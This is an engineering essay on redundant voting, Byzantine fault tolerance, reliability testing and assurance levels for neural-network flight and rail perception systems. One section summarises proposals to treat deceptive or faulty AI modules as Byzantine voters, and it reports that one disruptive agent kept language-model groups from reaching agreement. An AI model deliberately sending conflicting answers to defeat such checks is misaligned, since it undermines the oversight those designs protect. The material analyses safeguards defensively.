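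*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) offers limited support for separate inputs. Five networks received either the same picture of a handwritten letter or views of a three-dimensional digit from different angles. With different views, adding networks clearly improved the combined result, although each network was much less accurate on its own. The two tests used different data, so they do not directly measure the benefit of separate views. It is also not known whether that benefit carries over to real driving sensors.

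Using separate cameras does not remove the need for different networks, because copies of one network can learn the same error in training and repeat it on several views of a scene. Nagao and Machida leave the search for the best combinations of images and models to future work.

### When the voter fails

A single voter enters the calculation in the same way as a single sensor. If each channel fails with probability 0.01 and the voter with probability 0.001, the system fails with probability 0.0013, more than four times as often as with a perfect voter. If the voter fails as often as a channel, the system fails more often than a single channel without a voter.

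Parhami notes that failures in voter hardware tend to be critical. Tedeschi and colleagues traced the wrong results that remained in their protected accelerator to faults in the voters and the error-correction logic. Wu and colleagues found no failures after a single fault, but their tests excluded the voters at the data's destination.

The usual remedy is to build three voters, each of which receives all three outputs and calculates its own command. If any two voters are enough, and they fail independently of the channels, the failure probability in the example falls to 0.0003. In practice, though, each flight computer often runs its own vote, as on the 777, so a computer failure also disables its voter.

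Three voters produce three commands, but an elevator can follow only one, so the commands must be combined, most safely as close to the control surface as possible. The Space Shuttle combined them through the force of its servos. If three equally strong servos drive one shaft, two pushing the right way overpower one pushing the wrong way, leaving the net force of a single servo. That force must still be enough to move the surface against the air. The shaft is also a single part, and voting cannot correct a jam in it.

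### A unit that sends different values to different channels

A *Byzantine fault* makes a unit send different values to different receivers, whereas the faulty channels discussed so far sent the same wrong value to all of them. This can happen without malice when a weak electrical signal halfway between 0 and 1 looks like a 0 to one computer and a 1 to another. In the NASA presentation *Notional 1FT Voting Architecture with Time-Triggered Ethernet*, Loveless (2016) warns that connecting all the computers to the same wire does not solve the problem, because they may still read the weak signal differently.

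Suppose computers A, B and C exchange sensor readings and each takes the median. A has read 56 and C has read 60. B is faulty and sends 50 to A but 70 to C. A gets a median of 56 from 50, 56 and 60, while C gets 60 from 56, 60 and 70. The two healthy computers now run the same network on different inputs, so their outputs may differ, and a comparison monitor with a tight threshold could report a fault in either.

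The computers could tell each other what B sent, but with three of them this is not enough. A has received 50 from B, and C reports that B sent 70. There are two possible explanations:

- B is healthy and sent 50 to both, and C is reporting falsely.
- B is faulty and sent 50 to A and 70 to C, and C is reporting correctly.

A has the same information in both cases. It must accept 50 in the first case because B is healthy, so it also accepts 50 in the second. By the same reasoning, C accepts the 70 it received. If B is faulty, the two healthy computers end up with different values.

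Adding a fourth participant, D, solves this problem. If B is healthy and C is faulty, A receives 50 from B, 50 relayed by D and 70 relayed by C, so the majority value is correct. If B is faulty and sends 50 to A, 70 to C and 65 to D, those three relay the numbers correctly and all end up with the same set. No value has a majority, so they all discard B's reading. In general, tolerating *f* Byzantine faults without authenticated messages takes at least 3*f* + 1 participants.

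The fourth participant can be a simple relay that doesn't calculate commands. Loveless counts 15 messages per exchange for three computers and a relay. Many launch vehicles avoid the relay by having each computer sign its messages. If C cannot forge B's signature, it cannot misreport what B sent, so three computers and 8 messages are enough. But Loveless considers signed messages too unreliable for long missions. Strong signatures take a lot of computation, and two receivers can read a single bit stuck halfway between 0 and 1 differently, yet both accept the message as valid.

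Three channels are still enough for the final output vote. If two healthy computers have the same input and propose 37, every voter outputs 37 regardless of what it receives from the third. With mid-value selection and healthy outputs of 2.0 and 2.1 degrees, a Byzantine channel can make the voters' outputs differ, but only between those two values. The computers may still disagree about which channel is faulty, so removing a channel requires a separate agreement step.

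Agreement guarantees only that the healthy computers use the same reading. If ice has blocked the sensors, the computers can all use the same wrong airspeed.

### Byzantine agreement among AI modules

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose treating unreliable or deceptive AI modules as Byzantine participants. Four modules would receive the same input, and the system would act only when at least three agreed. One module could then fail in any way at all, even by deliberately sending conflicting answers, and the other three would still reach a common decision. The paper describes an architecture and reports no experiments.

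The guarantee holds only if at most one of the four modules is faulty. deVadoss and Artzt state that it does not hold if one design flaw affects more modules than the system can tolerate, and that modules with a shared flaw could agree on a bad decision. In their driving example, four of five modules decide that an object on the road is a plastic bag, the fifth decides that it is a person, and the car drives on. The car would also drive on if the fifth module were right, because the votes would be the same.

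A stricter majority helps a little. On the hard inputs from the earlier difficulty example, each network is wrong with probability 0.5. If the wrong networks all give the same answer, a 2oo3 vote accepts a wrong answer half the time. A group of four that needs three matching votes does so in 5 of 16 cases, or 31 percent. But in another 6 of 16, the networks split two against two and make no decision, and an elevator has no safe default for such a case.

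Diversity also conflicts with exact agreement. In Loveless's design, healthy computers run identical software and produce identical outputs, so any difference reveals a fault. deVadoss and Artzt recommend different models and training data, but three such networks can reasonably propose 1, 3 and 5 degrees. They suggest reducing the outputs to a few common actions, such as "brake" or "continue", which works for some driving decisions but is too coarse for an elevator. They acknowledge that four modules need four times the computation and that several rounds of messages take time. They mention a 2oo3 voter as a faster alternative with weaker protection.

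He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, extend the theory to cover shared errors. They consider AI validators that approve changes to computer systems. A validator can follow the protocol perfectly and still approve a harmful change, and several may do so together because they share a model, data or tools. If *f* validators can behave arbitrarily and up to *e* others can make the same mistake, a harmful change can collect *f* + *e* votes. The number of votes required, *q*, must therefore satisfy

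*q* > *f* + *e*

With four modules, *q* = 3 and *f* = 1, the condition fails as soon as two of the remaining modules share an error. Requiring all four votes would block a harmful action unless every module approved it, but one dead module could then stop every decision. He and Yu outline a method for estimating *e* and argue that adding different agents helps only if it measurably reduces joint errors. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) likewise bases the choice of validators on measurements of how their errors correlate.

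The agreement protocol should run in conventional code. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of language models tried to settle on a number by exchanging messages. A single disruptive agent was enough to make them agree far less often, and the groups that failed usually reached no decision rather than a wrong one.

To guard against errors common to all the networks, deVadoss and Artzt suggest including a completely different algorithm, such as a simple rule-based system. But if the other three modules are networks and three votes are enough to decide the output, the networks can outvote that algorithm even when it is right, just as two networks can outvote a conventional channel in a 2oo3 vote.

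## Demonstrating reliability by testing and probability

The calculations so far assumed failure probabilities. Developers of a real system have to show that their figures are true, most directly by running the system and counting its failures. No test programme can last long enough to demonstrate the low failure rates that aircraft and trains require. Developers can test each channel separately and multiply the measured failure probabilities only if they can also show that the channels fail independently.

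### How long a test has to run

If a system fails at a constant rate of *p* per hour, it runs for *t* hours without failure with probability e^(−*pt*). To claim with 99 percent confidence that the rate is below *p*, developers need a failure-free run so long that a system with rate *p* would have only a 1 percent chance of completing it:

e^(−*pt*) = 0.01, so *t* = ln 100/*p* ≈ 4.6/*p*

| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one machine running continuously |
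|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,000 | 5.3 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 53 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 5,300 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 530,000 |

For the last row, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 1,500 years without a failure to reach 4.6 billion hours. A single failure would raise the total to 6.6 billion. Yet a requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

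For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, the same formula applies, with demands in place of hours. Demonstrating a failure probability of 10⁻³ takes about 4,600 failure-free demands. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider such tests feasible down to a probability of about 10⁻⁴.

The tests also have to resemble real use, since test flights without ice can't show how the system performs in ice. Simulation can produce many test hours quickly, but the result depends on how well the simulator represents ice.

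Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the test much. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures and fixes, and 70 times after 130. Faults that often cause failures show up early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

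A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. This is a particular problem for neural networks because retraining can change every weight, whereas a programmer may correct only one line of code. The hours that the old network ran may therefore be weak evidence of the new one's reliability.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at safety integrity level 4, even though, according to another part of the standard, demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

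### Why multiplying is tempting

If three independent channels each fail with probability *p*, a 2-out-of-3 vote fails with probability of about 3*p*². For the vote to fail less than once in a billion one-hour flights, each channel's failure probability would have to be below about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per flight. Showing this takes about 250,000 failure-free hours per channel, which a fleet could accumulate. Testing the voted system directly would take about 18,000 times as many hours.

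The saving depends on the channels failing independently. A channel with this failure probability fails once in about 55,000 hours. If shared failures can add at most another 10⁻⁹ to the vote's failure probability, no more than about one in 18,000 channel failures can be shared. To show this with 99 percent confidence, the developers would have to observe about 84,000 failures of one channel, none of them shared. At one failure every 55,000 hours, this would take 4.6 billion hours, the same as testing the whole system.

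Under ordinary conditions, it therefore takes at least as much testing to establish independence as to establish the reliability of the vote. The developers need some other argument for independence, and the experiments with multi-version software showed that separate development is not enough.

### A driverless freight train with two detectors

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, try to justify multiplying the failure probabilities of a neural and a conventional channel. They consider unstaffed freight trains travelling on open track at up to 120 kilometres an hour. The channels only detect obstacles, so the study concerns perception rather than control.

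The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle on it. Gleirscher and colleagues accept at most 10⁻⁷ such errors an hour, the limit for safety integrity level 3. They justify this limit on the grounds that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

One detection module contains two cameras. A neural network analyses the images from one, and conventional image-processing software analyses those from the other. The voter reports an obstacle if either channel does, and passes on the shorter distance if both do. It signals a fault if the channels disagree for too long. The researchers call this arrangement 2oo2, but in the trip convention it is 1oo2.

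The analysis begins with a *fault tree*, a diagram that works backwards from the hazard to the combinations of events that could cause it. The hazard occurs if the channels disagree and a momentary fault makes the voter ignore the warning, or if both channels miss the obstacle. Both can miss it because their cameras fail or because their recognition software fails.

The tree leaves out design faults in the voter, the links and the other hardware and software, because Gleirscher and colleagues assume that development to safety integrity level 4 has removed them. It includes only random hardware faults and obstacles that the recognition software cannot recognise.

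Fog, snow and sandstorms can affect both cameras at once. The researchers expect each camera to detect these conditions, because fog produces a series of identical images without shapes, and snow or sand produces random noise. If at least one channel raises the alarm, the train stops. Their later argument for independence covers only cases in which the cameras deliver usable images.

### Searching for obstacles that the network misses

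The next step is to estimate how often the network misses an obstacle. Gleirscher and colleagues first divide the images that it recognises as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other while the network's answer stays "obstacle". They propose to calculate these classes from the network's layers, after replacing any abrupt steps in the calculation with smooth approximations. For the conventional software, a class consists of all images for which the program follows the same path.

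The test then uses the *coupon collector's problem*, which asks how many packets a collector has to buy to complete a set of cards when each packet contains one random card. If card *i* appears with probability *p*ᵢ, the average number is

E(*X*) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − ∏ᵢ(1 − e^(−*p*ᵢ*x*))] d*x*

For ten equally common cards, this gives an average of 29 packets. If one of the ten appears in only one packet in a thousand, the average rises to about 1,000, because nearly all the packets are opened while waiting for the rare card.

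In the train test, the packets are images of obstacles and the cards are the classes:

1. Draw random images from a database until every known class has appeared at least once.
2. If many images fit no class, the network is missing obstacles. Retrain it on more images, calculate the new classes and start again.
3. Repeat the draw many times, and record how many images each run took.
4. Suppose that there is one more class, which the network misses and which makes up a fraction *p*ᵤ of all obstacles. Calculate how many runs would almost certainly include an image from it.
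5. Carry out the extra runs. If no such image appears, conclude with the chosen confidence that the known classes are complete.

Gleirscher and colleagues present this as an alternative to counting misses, which takes too many images when the error probability is very small. They cite an estimate of 10¹³ images for a probability of 10⁻¹². But the same limit applies to the hidden class. The chance that *n* random images include none from it is (1 − *p*ᵤ)ⁿ, so 99 percent confidence takes about 4.6/*p*ᵤ images, as in a plain count. Knowing the classes helps engineers check that the tests have exercised everything the network recognises, but it does not reduce the number of images needed to find what the network fails to recognise.

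This hardly matters for the study's numbers, because the reliability required of each channel is so low. Demonstrating a miss probability of 0.04 takes only 113 images without a miss, or somewhat more if the channel misses a few.

The image database matters much more. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that a large collection of images of obstacles on tracks exists and that a random mechanism can draw independent samples from it. The collection must also contain each kind of obstacle in a realistic proportion, since the test takes the frequency of each class from it. If it has no pictures of a fallen tree at dusk, the test treats *p*ᵤ for that obstacle as zero, whatever its value on the railway. Images from road traffic are unlikely to fill such gaps because, as Gleirscher and colleagues note, trains have to detect obstacles at different distances than cars do and determine whether each one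 is on their own track.

The same group keeps this approach in a later, longer report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023). They develop the mathematics for finding the classes and add a statistical test that gives an upper confidence limit for the network's remaining error. They argue that a test must take the network's internal structure into account to justify the claim that it has covered the whole network.

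### Testing whether two detectors fail independently

To multiply the two detectors' miss probabilities, Gleirscher and colleagues have to show that the misses are independent. For the hardware, they point out that the channels have different cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and do not communicate.

For the recognition software, the researchers propose a statistical test. Engineers would run both detectors on the same images and use an algorithm that Sun and colleagues published in 2020 to find the pixels essential to each detector's answer. They would then apply a χ² test, a standard check of whether two sets of observations are related. If the pixels are related, the engineers would retrain the network or change its structure. If not, the researchers conclude that the detectors miss obstacles independently.

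This conclusion does not follow, and the test may reject good detectors. Suppose 50 of 100 images show an obstacle on the left and 50 show one on the right, and both detectors find all of them. The essential pixels are then on the left for both detectors in 50 images and on the right for both in the other 50. If the positions were independent, we would expect 25 images for each of the four combinations of left and right. The χ² value is 100, above the threshold of 6.6 for a relation at the 1 percent level, because both detectors correctly locate the same obstacles.

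Two detectors can also pass the test and still miss the same obstacles. One might rely on an object's outline and the other on its surface texture, so their essential pixels differ. At dusk, both the outline and the texture may be too faint to detect.

Engineers could compare the detectors' misses instead of the pixels, but this takes many images. If each detector misses 4 percent of obstacles and the misses are independent, the expected number of joint misses in 1,000 images is 1.6. If joint misses were actually twice as common, a test at the 1 percent significance level would detect the dependence only about once in ten attempts, so failing to detect dependence is weak evidence that the misses are independent.

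### From two detectors to six

Gleirscher and colleagues then use a *Markov model* to calculate how often one module fails. Such a model describes a system as a set of states and gives a rate for each move between them. In every cycle, each channel takes an image, analyses it and sends its result to the voter, and each step can succeed or fail. The researchers leave the two detectors' miss probabilities as unknowns, so the model produces a formula that engineers can later fill in with measured values.

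Published results suggested to the researchers that neither kind of detector yet misses fewer than 2 percent of obstacles. If each misses 4 percent, the module misses an obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. The researchers conclude that sensor and voter faults play no significant role, so their model adds little to this multiplication.

They also assume that a train encounters an obstacle or unusable images twice a day. One module would then fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, over a thousand times the limit. (The 2023 paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not match its own inputs, and Peleska and colleagues give the higher figure.)

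To meet the limit, the design combines three such modules, and the train brakes unless all three agree. An obstacle goes unnoticed only if all six detectors miss it. If the modules are independent, the hazard rate is

(2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is about 300 times better than required, but it comes with more false alarms. If each detector raises one a month at random, the train brakes needlessly about every five days. The published calculation covers only missed obstacles.

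The table lists the assumptions behind the result.

| Assumption | Effect if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| The train encounters an obstacle or unusable images twice a day | The hazard rate changes in proportion |
| Each detector misses 4 percent of obstacles | At 8 percent, the hazard rate is 64 times higher but still within the limit |
| The database contains every kind of obstacle in realistic proportions | The tests give a false miss probability |
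| The sampled images are independent | Many similar images count as separate evidence |
| The calculated classes match the real network | The tests may leave part of the network unexercised |
| Strict development has removed all other design faults | A fault in the voter could cancel correct warnings |
| At least one channel recognises fog, snow or sand | Both channels could report a clear track |
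| The two detectors in a module miss obstacles independently | The value 0.0016 is too low |
| The three modules miss obstacles independently | Cubing 0.0016 gives a result that is too low |

The last two assumptions matter most, and the final one has the least support. The independence test compares the two channels inside one module, but for the three modules, Gleirscher and colleagues equate independence with different training and different recognition software. However, the experiments described earlier found that networks with different designs and training still make many of the same errors.

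Under Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model, even a few hard obstacles would push the hazard rate above the limit. Suppose each detector misses half of the obstacles in a hard group that makes up 1 percent of the total, and few enough of the others to keep its overall miss rate at 4 percent. All six then miss a hard obstacle with probability 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64. The hazard rate becomes 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, 130 times the limit. To stay within the limit, hard obstacles would have to make up less than one in 10,000 of the total.

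Gleirscher and colleagues also rely on a rule in the railway standard EN 50129 that exempts systems with such low module failure rates from detecting triple faults. They acknowledge that the standard accepts redundancy as a defence only against random hardware faults, whereas a trained network's misses are systematic. They use a newer standard for autonomous systems to address this gap.

Engineers could avoid the independence assumption by testing all six detectors together. If a train encounters two obstacles a day, the limit of 10⁻⁷ an hour allows 1.2 joint misses per million obstacles. Showing this takes about 3.8 million obstacles without a joint miss. One train would need more than 5,000 years to encounter that many. Staged or simulated scenes could supply them faster, but the result would depend on how realistic those scenes were.

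### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which probabilities can be multiplied without assuming that failures are independent. Their example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. Regulators required it to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The second channel is hard-wired and much simpler.

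The argument uses the probability that the simple channel has any fault. Littlewood and Rushby call a channel *perfect* if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. Engineers cannot be certain that the simple channel is perfect, so it is only "possibly perfect", and *p*_B is the probability that it is imperfect. The complex channel fails on a random demand with probability *p*_A.

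On any demand, there are four possibilities:

- The complex channel works and the simple channel is perfect. The system works.
- The complex channel works and the simple channel is imperfect. The system works.
- The complex channel fails and the simple channel is perfect. The system works.
- The complex channel fails and the simple channel is imperfect. The system may fail.

Littlewood and Rushby make the cautious assumption that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. The system's failure probability is then at most the probability of the last case. With *p*_A = 10⁻³ and *p*_B = 10⁻², this gives

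*p*_A × *p*_B = 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

The probabilities can be multiplied because the demand does not affect whether the simple channel has a fault. If one complex channel fails, the demand is probably a hard one, which makes a second complex channel more likely to fail too. But a hard demand cannot put a fault into the simple channel, because any fault there has existed since engineers built it.

The argument suits a neural channel paired with a simple conventional one when either can trigger the safe action. Engineers can test the network on 4,600 representative demands to support a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand, whereas testing directly for 10⁻⁵ would take 460,000 demands. They do not have to know which inputs are hard for the network or whether the same inputs are hard for the conventional channel.

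Evidence for the conventional channel must come mainly from analysis, such as a mathematical proof that its program meets a short list of safety properties. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *p*_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. A single failure in the final tests disproves perfection, and engineers must then replace the channel.

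The conventional detector in the freight-train study does not qualify because it misses at least 2 percent of obstacles and is therefore certainly imperfect. With *p*_B = 1, the formula gives only the network's own failure probability. The laser-scanner algorithm in Perception Simplex is a better candidate because it is certain to detect any obstacle above a given height at a given distance. The claim of perfection would cover those obstacles but not a low object on the ground.

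### Doubts that affect both channels

The formula takes *p*_A and *p*_B as known, but assessors can only estimate them. One discovery can change both estimates. For example, if the network fails a test because the engineers misunderstood a requirement, the conventional channel may have the same mistake.

Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* that something common to both channels makes the system fail:

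*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause failure. With this value, the example gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Better channels could not bring the total below *C*. If *p*_A and *p*_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be slightly above 10⁻⁵.

Another method, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, gives a level of confidence instead of adding *C*. An assessor might be 95 percent confident that *p*_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 percent confident that *p*_B is. The doubts of 5 and 10 percent add to 15 percent, so the assessor can be 85 percent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the original argument to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".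 An assessor's beliefs about the two channels can still depend on each other.

### Monitors for systems that cannot stop

An aircraft has no equivalent of shutting down a reactor, so Littlewood and Rushby adapt the argument to a complex channel with a simple monitor. If the complex channel fails at a rate *F* per hour and the monitor is imperfect with probability *p*_B, undetected failures occur at a rate of at most

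*M* + *F* × *p*_B

where *M* is the rate of failures from parts that both use, such as sensors. A network that fails once in 10,000 hours, with a monitor that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being imperfect, would have at most 10⁻⁷ undetected failures an hour from this source, plus *M*. The monitor only reports the failure, so something else, such as the conventional backup in a Simplex system, still has to control the aircraft safely.

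False alarms need a separate calculation because the monitor can cause them on its own. When false alarms are dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby think the probability that the monitor is imperfect with respect to them may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. This probability can be higher if tests show a low false-alarm rate.

A monitor that works perfectly can still do harm if engineers chose the wrong property for it to check. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in 1997. Its monitor was specified to treat roll rates above 40 degrees a second as evidence of a faulty data connection and trigger an automatic reset. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the main flight instruments for a while as the pilots tried to recover. A monitor for a neural controller could make the same kind of error if it treated every rapid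 elevator movement as a fault and disconnected the network during a violent gust.

In another case, on an Airbus A340 in 2005, two engines stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks had plenty of fuel. A separate unit could warn of low fuel, but the warning computer discarded its signal unless both fuel-control computers had failed. One of those computers could no longer send commands to the pumps, yet the system still rated it the healthier of the two. The fuel system and its alarm relied on the same faulty criterion for a healthy computer, and *M* has to include shared faults of this kind.

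### Why a majority vote loses the bound

In a 2-out-of-3 vote with two networks and one conventional channel, the two networks can outvote the conventional channel even if it is perfect. Let *q*₂ be the probability that both networks fail on a demand and *q*₁ the probability that exactly one does. If both fail, the vote fails. If only one fails, the vote can fail only if the conventional channel is imperfect. With the same cautious assumption as before, the vote's failure probability is at most

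*q*₂ + *q*₁ × *p*_B

The quality of the conventional channel does not affect the term *q*₂. To estimate *q*₂, engineers have to know how often two complex channels fail together, which is the problem the possibly-perfect argument avoids.

The table compares three arrangements, leaving out *C*. Each network fails with probability 10⁻³, and *p*_B is 10⁻². In the last column, when one network fails, the other also fails a quarter of the time, as in the earlier difficulty example.

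| Arrangement | Networks fail independently | Networks share a quarter of their failures |
|---|---|---|
| One network and the conventional channel, either can trigger the safe action | 10⁻⁵ | Does not apply |
| Two networks and the conventional channel, any of them can trigger it | 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Two networks and the conventional channel, majority vote | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

With shared failures, the majority vote may have a failure probability of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, which is 27 times the bound for a single network used alongside the same conventional channel. Proving the conventional channel perfect would reduce this only to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The advantage of the majority vote is that one false alarm cannot stop the machine.

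With two conventional channels and one network, part of the bound applies again. If both conventional channels are perfect, the vote cannot fail. If each has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, failures that involve the network add at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the vote's probability of failure. The vote can also fail if both conventional channels are imperfect and fail together, so the assessor has to estimate how likely they are to share a fault.

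## Assurance levels, standards and regulators

Testing cannot practically show that an elevator control system fails less than once in a billion hours, so aviation regulators also rely on assurance levels. A function's level depends on the worst effect its failure could have, from A for catastrophic effects to E for no effect on safety. Higher levels require more evidence that engineers have found and removed systematic faults.

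A neural network that controlled the elevator alone would have to meet level A. Fenn and colleagues found no agreed way to show that a network has reached a given level, and no broadly accepted way to determine how often it fails. In a 2020 report, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean claimed to have determined failure rates for machine learning in a safety-critical aviation application. Fenn and colleagues object that the two organizations withheld the explanation of their method from the public.

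Engineers commonly measure how thoroughly they have tested conventional software by recording which parts of the program the tests exercised. This measure provides almost no information about a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test flight in calm air could therefore reach 100 percent coverage without showing how the network behaves in icing conditions.

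### Lowering the level of one element

A designer can avoid developing a complex function to level A by adding a simpler element that contains its errors. If a monitor disconnects the main function whenever its output is dangerous, an error in the main function is catastrophic only if the monitor fails too. Under the aviation guidance ARP4754A, the designer can then develop the monitor to level A and the main function to level C, provided they are independent. Most of the effort goes into the monitor, which is smaller and easier to verify.

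An elevator also needs something to take over after the disconnection. The table shows typical allocations for a level A function. Fenn and colleagues discuss the adaptations for neural networks in the last two rows.

| Arrangement | Main function | Monitor | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional function with a monitor | C | A | None |
| Conventional function with a backup | A | None | C |
| Network with a backup | C | None | A |
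| Network with a monitor and a backup | C | A | A |

The saving depends on the monitor being much cheaper to develop than the function it checks, and Fenn and colleagues doubt that this is true for neural networks. If there are several monitors or backups, the software that chooses between them may have to decide under uncertainty and may need machine learning to do so. That software would then be at least as hard to assure as the original network, unless engineers can specify the choice precisely enough to verify it formally.

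A second source of commands does not always justify a lower assurance level. In the ACAS-Xu design described earlier, the stored table does not correct the networks in the situations assigned to them. Fenn and colleagues therefore conclude that the networks, the table and the selection logic all keep the full assurance level of the function.

### Three conditions for a neural function

When a level A monitor, switch and backup surround a neural network, current development rules set three conditions, according to Fenn and colleagues:

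1. Engineers develop the network to at least level C, and the manufacturer takes credit for the architecture only once.
2. The monitor correctly detects every failure condition of the network under all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the network can make the monitor fail.

The limit on credit prevents a manufacturer from counting the same kind of protection at two levels of the design. If it has already lowered the assurance level of the whole electronic control system from A to C because the aircraft has a separate mechanical backup, it cannot then use a monitor to justify lowering a network inside that system below C.

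Fenn and colleagues think separation could satisfy the third condition, for instance if the monitor has its own processor and power supply. They are unsure whether a neural network can meet the first two. To meet the first, engineers would need an accepted way to show that the network has reached level C. The most developed candidate is *learning assurance*, which checks the training data, the training process and the performance of the finished model.

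The second condition requires engineers to know all the ways the network can fail. They often search for failures in conventional software with a list of guidewords: an output can be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. A wrong value is much harder to detect than a missing one. Fenn and colleagues also suggest that neural networks may need additional guidewords. Until engineers have a complete list of failures, they cannot show that the monitor detects them all.

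The words "under all operating conditions" add another difficulty, because engineers have to describe those conditions completely. They can list ranges of airspeed and altitude, but not everything a camera might see on approach to a runway.

A Simplex monitor makes the second condition easier to meet because it does not have to recognise a wrong angle. Engineers must instead show that they have correctly calculated the states from which the backup can recover.

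### Would a vote with two networks earn the same credit?

A 2oo3 system might have two networks at level C and a conventional control law at level A. Any two wrong channels can make the vote fail, so the rule that allows a level C element has to hold for every pair of channels.

| Pair that can defeat the vote | Levels | Contains a level A channel? |
|---|---|---|
| First network and conventional law | C and A | Yes |
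| Second network and conventional law | C and A | Yes |
| Both networks | C and C | No |

The last pair breaks the rule, so at least two of the three channels would have to be at level A, and one of the networks would need the level that the designer hoped to avoid. ARP4754A also allows two independent elements at level B instead of one at A and one at C. Both networks would then have to reach level B, and the manufacturer would have to show that they do not share errors. The measurements of shared errors described earlier make independence hard to claim even for networks of different designs.

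The vote also fails the second and third conditions of Fenn and colleagues. It does not detect any error that the two networks share, and in the earlier ice example the comparison monitor then disconnects the conventional law. A failure of the networks would therefore disable the only channel that could have contained it, however well engineers had separated the hardware.

A vote with one network and two conventional laws passes the pair test if both laws are at level A, because every pair then contains a level A channel. The network could stay at level C. But if one law fails, only the network and the other law remain, and the designer has to give the law precedence or lose the justification for keeping the network at level C. As shown earlier, such a network adds little to the aircraft's performance.

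The vote can instead be part of the main function, with the monitor and backup outside it. Three networks, or two networks and a conventional control law, would produce one command at level C, and a level A monitor would decide whether to accept it. Fenn and colleagues consider a main function made of several simpler networks. Each might be easier to monitor, but they think problems with the timing and consistency of several monitors could cancel out this advantage.

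### An assurance argument for a mixed vote

An *assurance argument* breaks a claim about safety into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. In the example here, a 2oo3 system compares the outputs of two differently trained networks and a conventional control law, and sends the middle value to the elevator. Outside the vote, a Simplex monitor can switch control to a separate conventional backup.

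The main claim is that errors in the networks cause a loss of pitch control less than once in a billion flight hours.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The requirements cover every dangerous condition, including ice | Hazard assessment, a second team's analysis, flight records |
| A fault in one channel cannot move the command outside the range of two correct channels | Proof of the median rule, fault-injection tests |
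| Each network meets level C | Data reviews, tests on unseen flights, tests on the flight computer |
| If both networks are wrong, the monitor switches while the backup can still recover (weakest step) | Calculated recovery region, simulation, flight tests |
| The monitor and backup meet level A | Reviews, formal proofs and tests of conventional software |
| No failure in the vote can disable the monitor or backup | Separate sensors, processors and power supplies |
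| The manufacturer has not used the same credit elsewhere | Allocation of levels for the whole aircraft |

The claim about timely switching is the weakest because it depends on a model of the aircraft. Ice changes the airflow over the tail, so a clean aircraft may recover from a state that an iced one cannot. If engineers calculated the recovery region for a clean tail, the monitor could switch too late in icing, the condition that misleads both networks.

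A calculation shows how much depends on this step. Suppose each network fails on one flight in a thousand, each flight lasts an hour, and a quarter of one network's failures coincide with the other's. Both networks then fail together with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. To keep the loss of control below 10⁻⁹, the monitor and backup may fail in only

10⁻⁹/(2.5 × 10⁻⁴) = 4 × 10⁻⁶

of those cases, or four in a million. Supporting this figure by testing alone, with 99 percent confidence, would take about 1.15 million successful recoveries in realistic conditions.

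With a single network and no vote, the monitor would have to handle one failure in a thousand flights, and the limit would be one in a million. The vote therefore relaxes the requirement on the monitor and backup by a factor of about four, and the backup also takes over less often. But the argument depends much more on the monitor than on the vote. Without the monitor, the manufacturer would have to show that the two networks fail together less than once in a billion hours.

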